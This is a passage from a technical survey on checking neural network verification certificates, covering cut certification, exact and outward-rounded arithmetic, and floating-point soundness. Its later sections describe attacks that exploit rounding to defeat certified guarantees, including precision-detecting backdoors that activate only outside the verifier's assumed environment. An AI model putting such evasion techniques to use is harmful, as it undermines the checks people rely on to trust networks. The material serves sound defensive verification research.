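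According to Hojny and colleagues, VIPR can't yet certify presolving, the simplification of a problem before the search, so SCIP's certificate covers only the simplified problem. A separate certificate for presolving exists for problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, but a network encoding also has continuous variables. To produce a complete proof, a verifier would have to switch presolving off.

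### Cuts inferred from closed branches

Integer programming solvers don't scale to large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore take cuts from the verifier's own search. Their method, BICCOS, starts from a branch that the verifier has closed. If the property holds whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the search no longer needs to consider that combination, and BICCOS adds

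$$s_1 + s_3 \ge 1.$$

In general, let $P$ be the neurons that the closed branch assumes active and $N$ those it assumes inactive. The cut is

$$\sum_{i \in P} s_i - \sum_{i \in N} s_i \le |P| - 1.$$

On two benchmarks with networks of 14 to 32 million parameters, cuts from the integer programming solver gave no improvement over β-CROWN. BICCOS raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 125 on one and from 135 to 140 on the other.

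These cuts have a different meaning from the ones above. A closed branch usually contains real inputs, and the cut removes them because the verifier has proved that they satisfy the property. For the claim $a_3 < \tfrac74$, for example, the branch $z_1 \le 0$ closes because $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$ there. The inferred cut is $s_1 \ge 1$, which makes the first neuron always active. This cut doesn't hold for every input to the network, since $z_1 = -1$ at $(-1, 0)$, but the search can use it because it holds for every counterexample.

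Like other bounds that assume the property fails, such a cut is valid only for counterexamples, and the checker must mark it as such. Gokavarapu overlooks this restriction in a similar rule, which allows the negated property in its linear system but treats the resulting clause as holding for every true behaviour of the network. In the example, the rule would also yield a clause stating that the first neuron is always active.

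An inferred cut is easier to justify than an imported one, because its evidence is the closed branch's own witness. A VIPR-style proof splits on $s_1 + s_3 \le 0$ or $s_1 + s_3 \ge 1$. In the first case both neurons are inactive, and the branch's witness contradicts the negated property. The second case is the cut itself, so unsplitting finishes the proof.

BICCOS also strengthens its cuts. The plain version of a cut rarely helps within the same tree, because the remaining branches often satisfy it already. BICCOS drops the branch's splits that seem to contribute least to the bound, then tries to prove the property again. If the proof succeeds, the cut involves fewer neurons and excludes more cases. BICCOS also merges cuts, for example $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$ and $s_1 - s_2 \le 0$ into $s_1 \le 0$. A checker can confirm this merge with VIPR's rules by adding the two cuts, halving the result to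 get $s_1 \le \tfrac12$, and rounding the right side down to 0.

The original branch's witness is not enough to prove a strengthened cut, so the verifier must export the witness for the reduced set of splits. This second proof may use earlier cuts, so the verifier must number the cuts in the witness, as it does the intermediate bounds, to rule out circular proofs.

Some of the witnesses a proof needs may also lie outside the final tree. Before the main search, BICCOS explores several trees at once, shares their cuts, and then discards all but one tree. Exporting only the remaining tree would leave some of its cuts without proof, so the verifier must also keep the closed branches of the discarded trees that justify cuts used in the final proof.

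## Exact rational or outward-rounded interval arithmetic in the checker

A checker can make rounding errors too, and one in the wrong direction can make it accept a false bound. It can avoid this by calculating in exact fractions, or by using floating point and always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a certifier that used neither exact rational nor outward-rounded interval arithmetic. It relied on a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. For networks with very small weights, rounding made the certifier compute a constant of 0, as if the output never changed. An attacker can produce such weights by repeatedly halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's, without changing the network's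 function.

### Exact arithmetic with dyadic numbers

A single-precision weight is a dyadic rational, an integer of at most 24 bits times a power of two. Sums and products of dyadic rationals are also dyadic, so the checker can store every number in a backward pass as an integer with a power-of-two scale. This avoids reducing fractions to lowest terms, which takes much of the time in general rational arithmetic. Input limits such as 0.1 or 8/255 are not dyadic, but the checker can move them outwards to nearby dyadic numbers, because a proof for a slightly larger input box also covers the original.

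Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella made a similar choice in 2006 in *The Parma Polyhedra Library*, for a library that calculates with systems of linear inequalities. The library stores integer coefficients because fractions would be slower without expressing anything more. They ruled out floating-point coefficients because an error in the wrong direction can invalidate the whole computation.

Exact numbers get longer at every layer. Suppose the current coefficients are integers of $b$ bits, the weights are integers of $w$ bits, and each new coefficient is a sum of $n$ products. The new coefficients then need up to

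$$b + w + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

bits. If all weights in a layer have similar sizes, $w$ is about 24. A weight that is $2^{20}$ times smaller than the largest one still has 24 significant bits, and they lie 20 places further to the right, so $w$ rises to 44. With 256 neurons per layer and slopes of 8 bits, the numbers grow by 40 to 60 bits per layer. After ten layers they have 400 to 600 bits, or seven to ten 64-bit machine words. Multiplying such a number by a weight takes time proportional to its length, so the time for a whole pass grows with the square of the depth. This is slow compared with ordinary floating point but quite manageable.

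### Exact slopes and their denominators

This estimate assumes that the slopes are dyadic too. The slope $u/(u-l)$ of a triangle's upper edge usually isn't, even when $l$ and $u$ are. If $u = U/2^k$ and $l = -L/2^k$ for positive integers $U$ and $L$, the slope is $U/(U+L)$, and each neuron has its own denominator. To add terms from 256 neurons, the checker needs a common denominator, which can have nearly as many bits as all 256 denominators combined.

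The next layer's limits inherit this long denominator, and its slopes are quotients of these limits. In the example, the limit $z_3 \le \tfrac74$ led to the bound $a_3 \le \tfrac{56}{33}$. The 3 in $33 = 3 \cdot 11$ comes from the first layer's slopes $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$, and the 11 comes from the third ReLU's slope, $\tfrac{7}{11}$. Denominators grow much longer in a wide network. The following estimates assume 256 unstable neurons per layer, denominators that share few factors, and limits that the checker never rounds.

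| Hidden layer | Bits per number with dyadic slopes | Bits per number with exact slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 180 | 4 million |
| 4 | 240 | 1 billion |

Rounding the limits outwards to 16 bits prevents this explosion, but each layer can still add about 4,000 bits. Multiplying each triangle inequality by $u - l$ removes the fraction, but this doesn't help in a replay because the denominator reappears in the multiplier that the checker has to compute.

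Rounding the slope to a dyadic number and raising the intercept solves the problem. Let $P$ be the multiple of $\tfrac{1}{256}$ nearest to $u/(u-l)$. The smallest valid intercept is then $\max(-Pl, (1-P)u)$, which is dyadic whenever $l$ and $u$ are. The new line touches the ReLU at one end of the interval and lies above it at the other end by the slope's rounding error times $u - l$. This gap is at most $(u-l)/512$.

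In the example the slopes become $\tfrac{171}{256}$ and $\tfrac{85}{256}$, and both intercepts become $\tfrac{171}{256}$. The upper bound on $z_3$ is then

$$z_3 \le \frac{171 z_1 + 85 z_2 + 342}{256} - 1 = \frac{256 x_1 + 86 x_2 + 86}{256} \le \frac{107}{64}.$$

The exact slope for the third ReLU would now be $\tfrac{107}{171}$. The nearest multiple of $\tfrac{1}{256}$ is $\tfrac58$, with intercept $\tfrac{321}{512}$, and the final bound is

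$$a_3 \le \frac58 \cdot \frac{107}{64} + \frac{321}{512} = \frac{107}{64} \approx 1.672.$$

This is only 0.005 above $\tfrac53$, so it still proves $a_3 < \tfrac74$, and every denominator in the proof is a power of two.

### Values that no fraction equals

The sigmoid, tanh and exponential functions usually have irrational values, so even a checker that uses exact rational arithmetic must enclose those values in intervals. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) does this in the proof assistant Coq, using intervals with rational endpoints.

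The checker needs only an upper bound on the square root in a Euclidean norm. Tobler and colleagues use Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a positive estimate $r$ of $\sqrt{x}$ with $\tfrac12(r + x/r)$. The new value is never below $\sqrt{x}$, so the checker can stop after any step. For $\sqrt2$, starting from 2, the estimates are $\tfrac32$, $\tfrac{17}{12}$ and $\tfrac{577}{408}$, and the last is within 0.000003 of the root.

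*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes how to use enclosures for attention, where the output is an average of values $c_i$ with softmax weights and each score $s_i$ lies in a known interval. The smallest possible average over $K$ positions is the smallest of $K + 1$ candidates. With the values sorted in increasing order, each candidate sets the scores of the first $m$ values to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. A conservative evaluation encloses each exponential in an interval, carries the intervals through the sums and the division, and takes the smallest lower end among the candidates.

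For instance, take $s_1 \in [0, 1]$, $s_2 = 0$, $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 1$. The smallest average is $1/(1 + e) \approx 0.26894$. If the checker uses the bound $e \le 2.719$, it gets the valid lower bound $1/3.719$, which it can round down to 0.2688. The success rates reported in *Vertex-Softmax* mostly come from a faster implementation in ordinary floating point. *Vertex-Softmax* acknowledges that this implementation does not itself produce a floating-point certificate.

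### Exact arithmetic in proof assistants

Exact arithmetic suits proof assistants because the soundness proof doesn't need a theory of rounding. The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues uses exact arithmetic. The best-known precedent is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. Part of that proof consists of bounds on linear programs.

According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), an ordinary solver, GLPK, computed approximate dual solutions. A separate program adjusted them until they were precise enough to prove each result, and multiplied them by a power of ten to make them integers. The proof assistant HOL Light then added up the inequalities in formal integer arithmetic for each of 43,078 linear programs. The search for dual solutions happened once, outside HOL Light, which only had to load the saved files. *Formal Computations and Methods*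 (Solovyev, 2013) describes the procedures for linear programs and the efficient formal arithmetic they required.

Obua had already used interval arithmetic for a similar purpose in *Proving Bounds for Real Linear Programs in Isabelle/HOL*, which worked on the roughly 100,000 linear programs in the original proof of the Kepler conjecture. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture* explains that this method, like the safe bound, uses explicit limits on the variables to turn an approximate dual solution into a rigorous bound, and that interval arithmetic makes the matrix products reliable.

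Proof assistants can also compute intervals for nonlinear functions. In *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, Solovyev and Hales (2013) built a HOL Light tool that can prove non-trivial inequalities in many variables within several seconds.

### Three ways to round outwards

Outside a proof assistant, floating point is usually much faster than exact rational arithmetic. IEEE 754 has modes that round every result down or up instead of to the nearest representable number. A checker can round down when computing the lower end of an interval and up when computing the upper end. It can also stay in the upward mode throughout, because rounding $-x$ up and then negating the result rounds $x$ down.

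Alternatively, the checker can keep the default rounding to nearest and move each result one floating-point number outwards. One step is enough because a correctly rounded result is off by at most half the gap to its neighbour. The intervals are up to twice as wide as with directed rounding, but the checker never has to change the rounding mode.

A long sum doesn't need an adjustment after every operation, because an error bound for the whole sum is known in advance. Let $\eta$ be the largest relative error of a single operation. (The literature calls it $u$, which here already stands for an upper limit.) In the sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$ with $n$ terms, each product passes through one multiplication and at most $n - 1$ additions. Each operation multiplies its result by some factor between $1 - \eta$ and $1 + \eta$, so each term picks up at most $n$ such factors. The computed sum therefore differs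 from the true one by at most

$$\gamma_n \sum_i |x_i y_i|, \qquad \gamma_n = \frac{n\eta}{1 - n\eta},$$

plus a tiny absolute term for products that are almost 0. This holds for every order of summation. A sum over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit gives the following values.

| Format | $\eta$ | $\gamma_{784}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | $2^{-11}$ | $0.62$ |
| Single precision | $2^{-24}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
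| Double precision | $2^{-53}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The possible error is proportional to the sum of the products' absolute values, which can be far larger than the sum itself. If the 784 products have an average absolute value of 0.1, their absolute values add up to 78.4, and the possible error is 0.0037 in single precision and $7 \times 10^{-12}$ in double. If the products nearly cancel, the single-precision error can exceed the result.

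The formula gives no bound once $n\eta$ reaches 1, which happens at 2,048 terms in half precision. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, built a certifier that rejects networks that reach this limit. One of them, a classifier of small colour images, has 3,072 inputs, so $n\eta = 1.5$.

The sum of absolute values is itself a floating-point result, so it may be slightly too small. To be safe, the checker has to divide it by $1 - \gamma_n$ and round up.

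### Using the error bound in a backward pass

A straightforward interval version of backward substitution stores two numbers for each coefficient. If a coefficient's interval contains 0, the interval doesn't determine whether to use the ReLU's upper or lower line, so the checker has to allow for both.

The error bound for sums avoids these intervals. Suppose the checker computes the new coefficients $\hat g = W^{\top} h$ in ordinary floating point. Entry $j$ is off by at most

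$$\rho_j = \gamma_n \sum_i |W_{ij}|\,|h_i|.$$

If the checker lowers the running constant by $\sum_j \rho_j \max(|l_j|, |u_j|)$, where $[l_j, u_j]$ is the interval of the neuron that $\hat g_j$ multiplies, it can treat $\hat g$ as exact from then on. This is the earlier residual correction for the case where only the size of each residual is known. It takes two ordinary matrix products per layer, one with the original entries and one with their absolute values. The additions that update the constant also need outward rounding.

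The loss depends mostly on the floating-point format. If each sum has 256 terms and the absolute values that contribute to a layer's correction add up to 10,000, the layer loses 0.15 in single precision, which is more than the margin of many properties, but only $3 \times 10^{-10}$ in double precision.

### What floating-point checking takes on trust

Each of these techniques relies on assumptions about the machine and the software. Directed rounding works only if the chosen rounding mode stays in force. On ordinary processors the mode is set per thread, so a multithreaded library may run some threads in the default mode. Compilers can also undo the intended rounding. With upward rounding, $-((-x) - y)$ gives $x + y$ rounded down, but an optimiser that simplifies the expression to $x + y$ rounds the sum up, which makes the interval's lower end too high.

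Floating-point formats represent numbers very close to 0, called subnormals, with reduced precision, but some software replaces them with 0 ("flushes" them) to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in single precision. The error of a tiny product can then be as large as $2^{-126}$ instead of $2^{-150}$. This hardly affects the bounds, but it invalidates an error analysis that assumes no flushing. Rounding outward from 0 to the next floating-point number may also fail, because that number is subnormal and the next operation may flush it back to 0.

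Library functions such as exp and tanh are the weakest point, because their results can differ between machines. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that MUSL, a C library, is documented to round the single-precision square root correctly, while its other functions are documented only as ones that should have small errors. Correctly rounded libraries exist, but the one that the paper considers lacks a square root. A checker that needs exp or tanh in single precision can feasibly test the function on all $2^{32}$ possible inputs. Double precision has $2^{64}$ inputs, which is too many to test, so a checker needs a proof or an assumption.

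### Matrix libraries and graphics processors

Matrix libraries are fast because they rearrange sums and distribute them over many processing units, but they usually don't let the user choose the rounding direction. The error bound for sums holds however the sums are rearranged, as long as the library computes sums of products in the stated precision. Some fast algorithms instead multiply combinations of matrix entries, and some graphics processors shorten single-precision inputs to about 11 significant bits unless the user turns this off. In both cases, $\gamma_n$ would be too small to bound the error.

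*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) describes GPUPoly, a verifier that runs DeepPoly's backward substitution on graphics processors. GPUPoly replaces every coefficient with an interval and uses its own matrix multiplication instead of a standard library's, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. It also widens each sum to cover the different orders in which the network itself might add the terms. These changes double the memory and more than double the number of floating-point operations.

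Soundness makes GPUPoly two or three times slower, which is small compared with the speedup from using a GPU. GPUPoly was still at least 190 times faster than a parallel CPU version of DeepPoly, and it proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

Later measurements show that single precision can be too coarse. When Murray ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers, it could prove almost nothing on four of them in its single-precision mode, but it lost no proofs to rounding in double precision. The single-precision result overstates the effect of rounding in the checker, because that mode also allows for rounding when the network itself runs.

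### A re-verification in double precision

The most detailed evidence on outward rounding comes from *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026), which concerns recurrent models. These models process text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. The paper first computed interval certificates in double precision, then ran a second program that repeats each operation with outward rounding. After a basic operation, this program moves each endpoint of the interval outwards to the next floating-point number. For sums and matrix products, it uses the rounding-error bound $\gamma_n$ and a term for tiny values.

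For exp, tanh, square roots and two related functions, the checker moves each computed bound outwards by four floating-point numbers. This is enough if the library's error never exceeds two units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers at the exact value. Four steps are necessary because the gap halves below each power of two, so if the exact value is just above a power of two and the computed value is just below it, an error of two units can span almost four of the smaller gaps.

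The two-unit limit is an assumption based on measurements. The largest error measured was 1.00 unit, across ten million random inputs per function plus adversarial inputs and inputs recorded from the real computations. Even the square root, which IEEE 754 requires to be correctly rounded, had an error of up to 0.53 units on this platform, slightly more than the 0.5 that correct rounding allows. A checker that moved each bound outwards by only one floating-point number after a square root would have wrongly assumed correct rounding.

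The paper also lists what else a re-verified certificate depends on:

- The re-verification program is correct. It passed comparisons with exact and high-precision arithmetic, and tests with deliberately inserted errors, but has no formal proof.
- Basic operations round correctly to the nearest number, subnormals survive, and the function that finds the next floating-point number is exact. Xie and Alanwar checked these properties on the type of machine they used.
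- The stored weights, tables and constants define the intended network.

None of the certificates that Xie and Alanwar re-verified failed. In one run, all 208,020 archived certificates passed. Most bounds moved by less than $3 \times 10^{-11}$ relative to $1 + |b|$, where $b$ is the bound, although some special cases moved by up to $4 \times 10^{-7}$. An earlier run also had no failures, but one of its validity checks passed only under an amendment that they wrote after the run.

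Outward rounding would have destroyed every certificate for two older types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU. Their intervals expand from step to step, and the rounding errors from about 1,460 unperturbed tokens grew with them. The rounding error in a single operation matters less than how much later steps magnify it. A deep feed-forward network can have the same problem if its intervals grow quickly from layer to layer.

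### Comparing the two

The clearest measured speed comparison comes from a closely related task, bounding how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Tobler and colleagues compute this bound by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by its own transpose. Each round doubles the length of the exact entries, so 24-bit weights would reach about 100,000 bits after 12 rounds. They therefore cut every entry to 16 decimal places after each round and add a bound on what they removed. Even so, the computation takes 20 minutes for a clothing classifier and hours for a larger image classifier.

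Murray's certifier performs the matrix products in double precision, bounds their rounding errors with $\gamma_n$, and does the rest in exact fractions. For the first layer of the larger classifier, this cuts the computation time from tens of hours to minutes, and choosing the smaller of two equivalent products cuts it further to seconds. Murray computes the error bound with the simple formula $n\eta/(1 - n\eta)$ because a slightly tighter one would take too long to compute exactly for sums of millions of terms.

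Exact arithmetic has the advantage in formal proof. Tobler and colleagues proved their program itself correct in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and could do so partly because Dafny compiles real numbers to exact fractions. Murray proved the mathematical theory in the proof assistant Rocq, using an existing formal library of floating-point error bounds, but the certifier that runs is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines with no formal proof.

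| | Exact arithmetic | Outward-rounded floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted base | Checker, compiler, integer library | Also rounding behaviour, subnormals, compiler settings and any library functions |
| Speed | Can be orders of magnitude slower | Roughly two to three times the work of an unsound version |
| Lost margin | None, except from deliberate rounding | Usually negligible in double precision, often too large in single |
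| Formal proof | Ordinary algebra | Needs a formal model of floating point |

The speed of exact arithmetic matters more if a checker runs a backward pass for every hidden neuron than if it runs only one. Exact dyadic arithmetic is the simpler choice for a small network or a single bound.

### Intervals first, exact arithmetic for close cases

A checker can also combine interval and exact arithmetic. It first uses outward-rounded floating-point arithmetic to compute an interval that contains the exact value of the witness's final upper bound. If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the checker accepts the witness. If the whole interval lies above, the checker rejects the witness, because the exact bound must also be above the threshold. The checker needs to repeat the calculation exactly only if the threshold falls inside the interval.

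Such cases should be rare in double precision because the intervals are so narrow. Floating-point methods also settled most leaves for integer programs, where Hoen and Gleixner suggest saving a partial proof made up of the decisions that pass and giving the unfinished parts of the search to an exact solver. A network checker could do the same with the leaves of a branch-and-bound tree.

Some claims always need the exact step. The original witness for the example proves $a_3 \le \tfrac53$ exactly, but no binary floating-point number equals $\tfrac53$, so an outward-rounded upper bound is always larger and cannot prove this claim.

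A third design performs outward rounding in integer arithmetic. After each layer, the checker rounds every coefficient to a multiple of $2^{-40}$ and corrects the constant for the difference. With 256 neurons whose values stay between $-10$ and 10, this loses at most

$$256 \cdot 10 \cdot 2^{-41} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

per layer. If the coefficients stay below 256, the weights take 44 bits and the slopes take 8, every sum fits into a 128-bit integer. The numbers no longer grow with depth, and the checker depends on neither the rounding mode nor the treatment of subnormals. Its soundness proof needs only integer arithmetic and the residual correction, although it will be slower than a floating-point matrix library.

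## What an accepted witness proves about a network

If the checker is sound, including its arithmetic, accepting a witness proves a theorem about the numbers in a file. Let $f$ be the function that the stored weights and biases define when every addition, multiplication and activation is exact. The theorem is

$$c^{\top} f(x) < t \quad \text{for every real vector } x \in B.$$

The proof from an accepted witness covers every real input in the box, including inputs that no floating-point number can represent. It applies to the weights exactly as stored, so it doesn't carry over to a pruned, retrained or half-precision copy of the network. It also assumes exact arithmetic, which ordinary deployed networks don't use.

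A rejected witness proves nothing about the property, because the relaxation may be too loose, the exported numbers too coarse, or the file damaged. Only a counterexample shows that the property is false.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The checker proves the theorem for the network as it reads the model file. If it transposes a weight matrix or pads a convolution differently, the proof is valid for some other network. Running the checker's version of the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with those of a standard runtime catches many such errors. (TorchLean reduces the risk by using one definition of the network for both execution and verification.)

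Property files can cause similar trouble. VNN-LIB, the format used in VNN-COMP, originally had no well-defined syntax or standard parser. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with parsers for several programming languages. A VNN-LIB file describes counterexamples, often as a list of alternatives, such as one for each wrong class. The checker has to rule out every alternative, so if its parser drops one, the checker proves less than the file specifies.

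The box limits the numbers that enter the network, which may differ from the original data. If a program divides pixel values by 0.3 before running the network, a box that allows changes of 0.1 to the processed image allows changes of only 0.03 to the original. Rounding can also push an input at the edge of the box outside it when the runtime stores the input. For example, the single-precision number nearest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1. A checker that moves the limits outwards to single-precision numbers covers these inputs.

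Finally, the proved property may not be the one the user needs. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that small networks compute rules such as tax schedules correctly, but note that the method certifies an outdated schedule just as readily. Robustness has a similar weakness, because it only requires the answer to stay the same. In real arithmetic, Murray's certifier proves robustness for 82.88% of the test points of a particle physics classifier that gets only 71.91% of them right. For about a fifth of the test points, it proves that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.

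### How rounding can break a proved property

A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so the order of the terms can change a sum. In single precision, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Adding the same three numbers as $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. Libraries choose the order to suit the hardware. *TAO* (2025) lists the order of summation, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling as reasons the outputs of deployed networks vary.

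Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They took images for which the verifier MIPVerify claimed robustness and darkened each one until the claim only just held. The correct class then had almost no lead for some permitted change to the image, and adding tiny random changes to the pixels could make the actual network misclassify it. They tested this attack on two small image classifiers, using five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and it succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of the 82 successes, 32 involved Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors than the others.

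Relaxation-based verifiers have some protection because their bounds are usually loose. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones. This protection fails when an attacker chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN reported robustness with a margin of about $10^{-7}$, and found counterexamples in all five implementations.

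Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't help here. Murray attacked Tobler and colleagues' exact, formally verified certifier and found false guarantees. For three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, these guarantees concerned only changes of about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ or less, which are too small to matter.

Murray then altered the classifier of handwritten digits by adding $10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in real arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust at the usual distance. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classifies differently in single precision.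 The same attack on a classifier of small colour images refuted 370 guarantees, 7.9% of the total.

### Backdoors that depend on the machine

An attacker can also design a network to behave differently on different machines. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) summarises such attacks, which Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity published in 2025. The attacks hide a backdoor that detects how the machine computes and activates only in certain environments, typically not the one the verifier assumes. One detector is the expression $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which distinguishes single from double precision.

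We can add this detector to the example network. Three extra neurons compute $p = 2^{24}$, $q = p + 1$ and $d = q - 2^{24}$, and the new output is $a_3 + 1 - d$. In real arithmetic $d = 1$, so the output is still $a_3$, and the witness for $a_3 < \tfrac74$ needs only a few extra rows for the constants. In single precision $q$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and $d$ is 0, so the output at $(1, 0)$ is 2. The checker correctly accepts the witness, but the deployed network violates the property.

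Another detector adds $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 in double precision, where the result depends on the order.

| Order | Computed result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $[2^{53},\; 2^{53} + 4]$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53} + 2$ | $[2^{53} + 2,\; 2^{53} + 2]$ |

Suppose a verifier and a deployed network both add $2^{53}$, 1 and 1 in double precision. The exact sum is $2^{53} + 2$, and interval arithmetic with outward rounding contains it whatever the order of addition. But if the verifier adds the two ones first, its interval contains only $2^{53} + 2$, while a network that adds them last, one at a time, gets $2^{53}$ under the default round-to-nearest mode. Outward rounding in a verifier or checker therefore guarantees a bound on the exact output, but the computed output can still fall outside that bound.

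Szász reports that a new verification method, implemented as FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, accounts for different summation orders and is the only one that can bound these backdoors. In February 2026 the team was still preparing the work for publication.

### When a proof meets a counterexample

Rounding also complicates disagreements between verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. A true property can become false when its constraints are relaxed this way, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

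In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the original limits exactly. They ran the network on the input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and used only the outputs from that run.

| Output of the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Effect on tools that answered "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property | Full | Penalty |
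| Misses a violation by at most $10^{-4}$ | Full | None |
| Misses by more | Penalty | None |

Two tools can still both earn full points for opposite answers. For example, the claim $a_3 < 1.00005$ is true because $a_3$ never exceeds 1, and a tool that proves it receives full points. A tool that submits $(1, 0)$ as a counterexample also receives full points, even though the output there is 1, which is 0.00005 short of a violation.

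Suppose a checker has accepted a witness, but the reference run shows an outright violation. Both can be correct, because the witness concerns $f$ and the counterexample concerns one floating-point execution of $f$. Evaluating the network at the reported input in exact fractions shows whether they are. If the exact output also violates the property, the supposed theorem is false, so something in the trusted base is wrong. If the exact output satisfies the property, rounding caused the violation and the proof stands. The counterexample is still a real failure of the network as executed by that runtime, and the competition would still penalise the tool that produced the proof.

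### Adding the network's rounding errors to the proof

A proof can also cover the deployed network if the checker bounds how far the computed values can stray from the exact ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a standard recursion for this. They state it for a single input, but it extends to the whole box if the checker replaces each activation with its largest absolute value, which follows from the intermediate bounds. Let $A^k$ hold these largest values for layer $k$, and let $\delta^k$ bound the errors in that layer. The input has no error, so $\delta^0 = 0$, and then

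$$\delta^k = |W^k|\,\delta^{k-1} + \gamma_n\bigl(|W^k|(A^{k-1} + \delta^{k-1}) + |b^k|\bigr).$$

The absolute values apply entry by entry, $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer plus one for the bias, and $\gamma_n$ is the rounding-error factor for sums from the previous section. The first term carries earlier errors through the weights, and the second bounds the errors this layer adds. A ReLU adds no rounding error and never enlarges an existing one. The result holds for every order of summation because $\gamma_n$ is valid for every order. If the witness's bound meets the threshold with a margin larger than the error at the output, the deployed network satisfies the property too.

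In the example, each neuron of the first layer can be off by $2\gamma_3$. These errors contribute $4\gamma_3$ to the error in the second layer. The second layer's arithmetic adds about $4\gamma_3$ more, since $a_1 \le 2$, $a_2 \le 1$ and the bias is $-1$, for a total of about $8\gamma_3$. The witness for $a_3 \le \tfrac53$ leaves a margin of $\tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$ below $\tfrac74$.

| Format | $\eta$ | Bound on the error in $a_3$ | Is the margin large enough? |
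|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | $2^{-24}$ | $0.0000014$ | Yes |
| Half precision | $2^{-11}$ | $0.012$ | Yes |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | $0.095$ | No |

The last format, common in AI hardware, keeps only eight significant bits. For the version of the network with the precision detector, the error bound for $q$ alone exceeds 1 in single precision, so the checker would not extend the proof to execution.

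A fixed safety margin would be less reliable. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because an attacker can scale up the errors. The margin has to come from the network's own weights.

The recursion also assumes that no number overflows and no tiny result loses precision. Murray's certifier checks at every layer that no sum can exceed the largest number in the format, and adds a small absolute error for tiny products.

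The recursion multiplies by $|W^k|$, so errors never cancel, and in a deep network the bound can grow as quickly as interval bounds do. A checker can instead include the errors in the backward pass. It replaces each layer equation with $z = Wa + b + r$, where $r$ is the new rounding error and $|r_i| \le \rho_i$, and lowers the constant by $\sum_i |h_i|\rho_i$. The earlier induction still works for the computed values, provided that the intermediate intervals enclose them.

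*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and Yin, 2024) uses an abstraction of this general kind. Its tool, FMIPVerify, replaces the floating-point network with one over real intervals that account for rounding, then applies an exact integer programming formulation. According to Murray, the tool's tests used images reduced to $7 \times 7$ pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

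### How many proofs survive

Murray measured the effect of rounding terms on six larger classifiers. The method proves that no input within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ changes the answer. Let $\hat m(x)$ be the winning class's lead over another class, computed from the network's floating-point outputs at $x$, and let $L$ limit how fast the exact lead can change. The condition is

$$\hat m(x) > L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon,$$

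where $E_0$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at $x$ and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at every input within distance $\varepsilon$. Both terms are necessary because $L$ applies only to exact evaluation. The argument goes from the computed lead at $x$ to the exact one, then to the exact lead at the other input, and from there to the computed lead. A linear-bound witness would need only $E_\varepsilon$, because the checker already bounds the exact output.

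The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves robustness, with execution in single precision.

| Classifier | Exact execution assumed | With rounding terms | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
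| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

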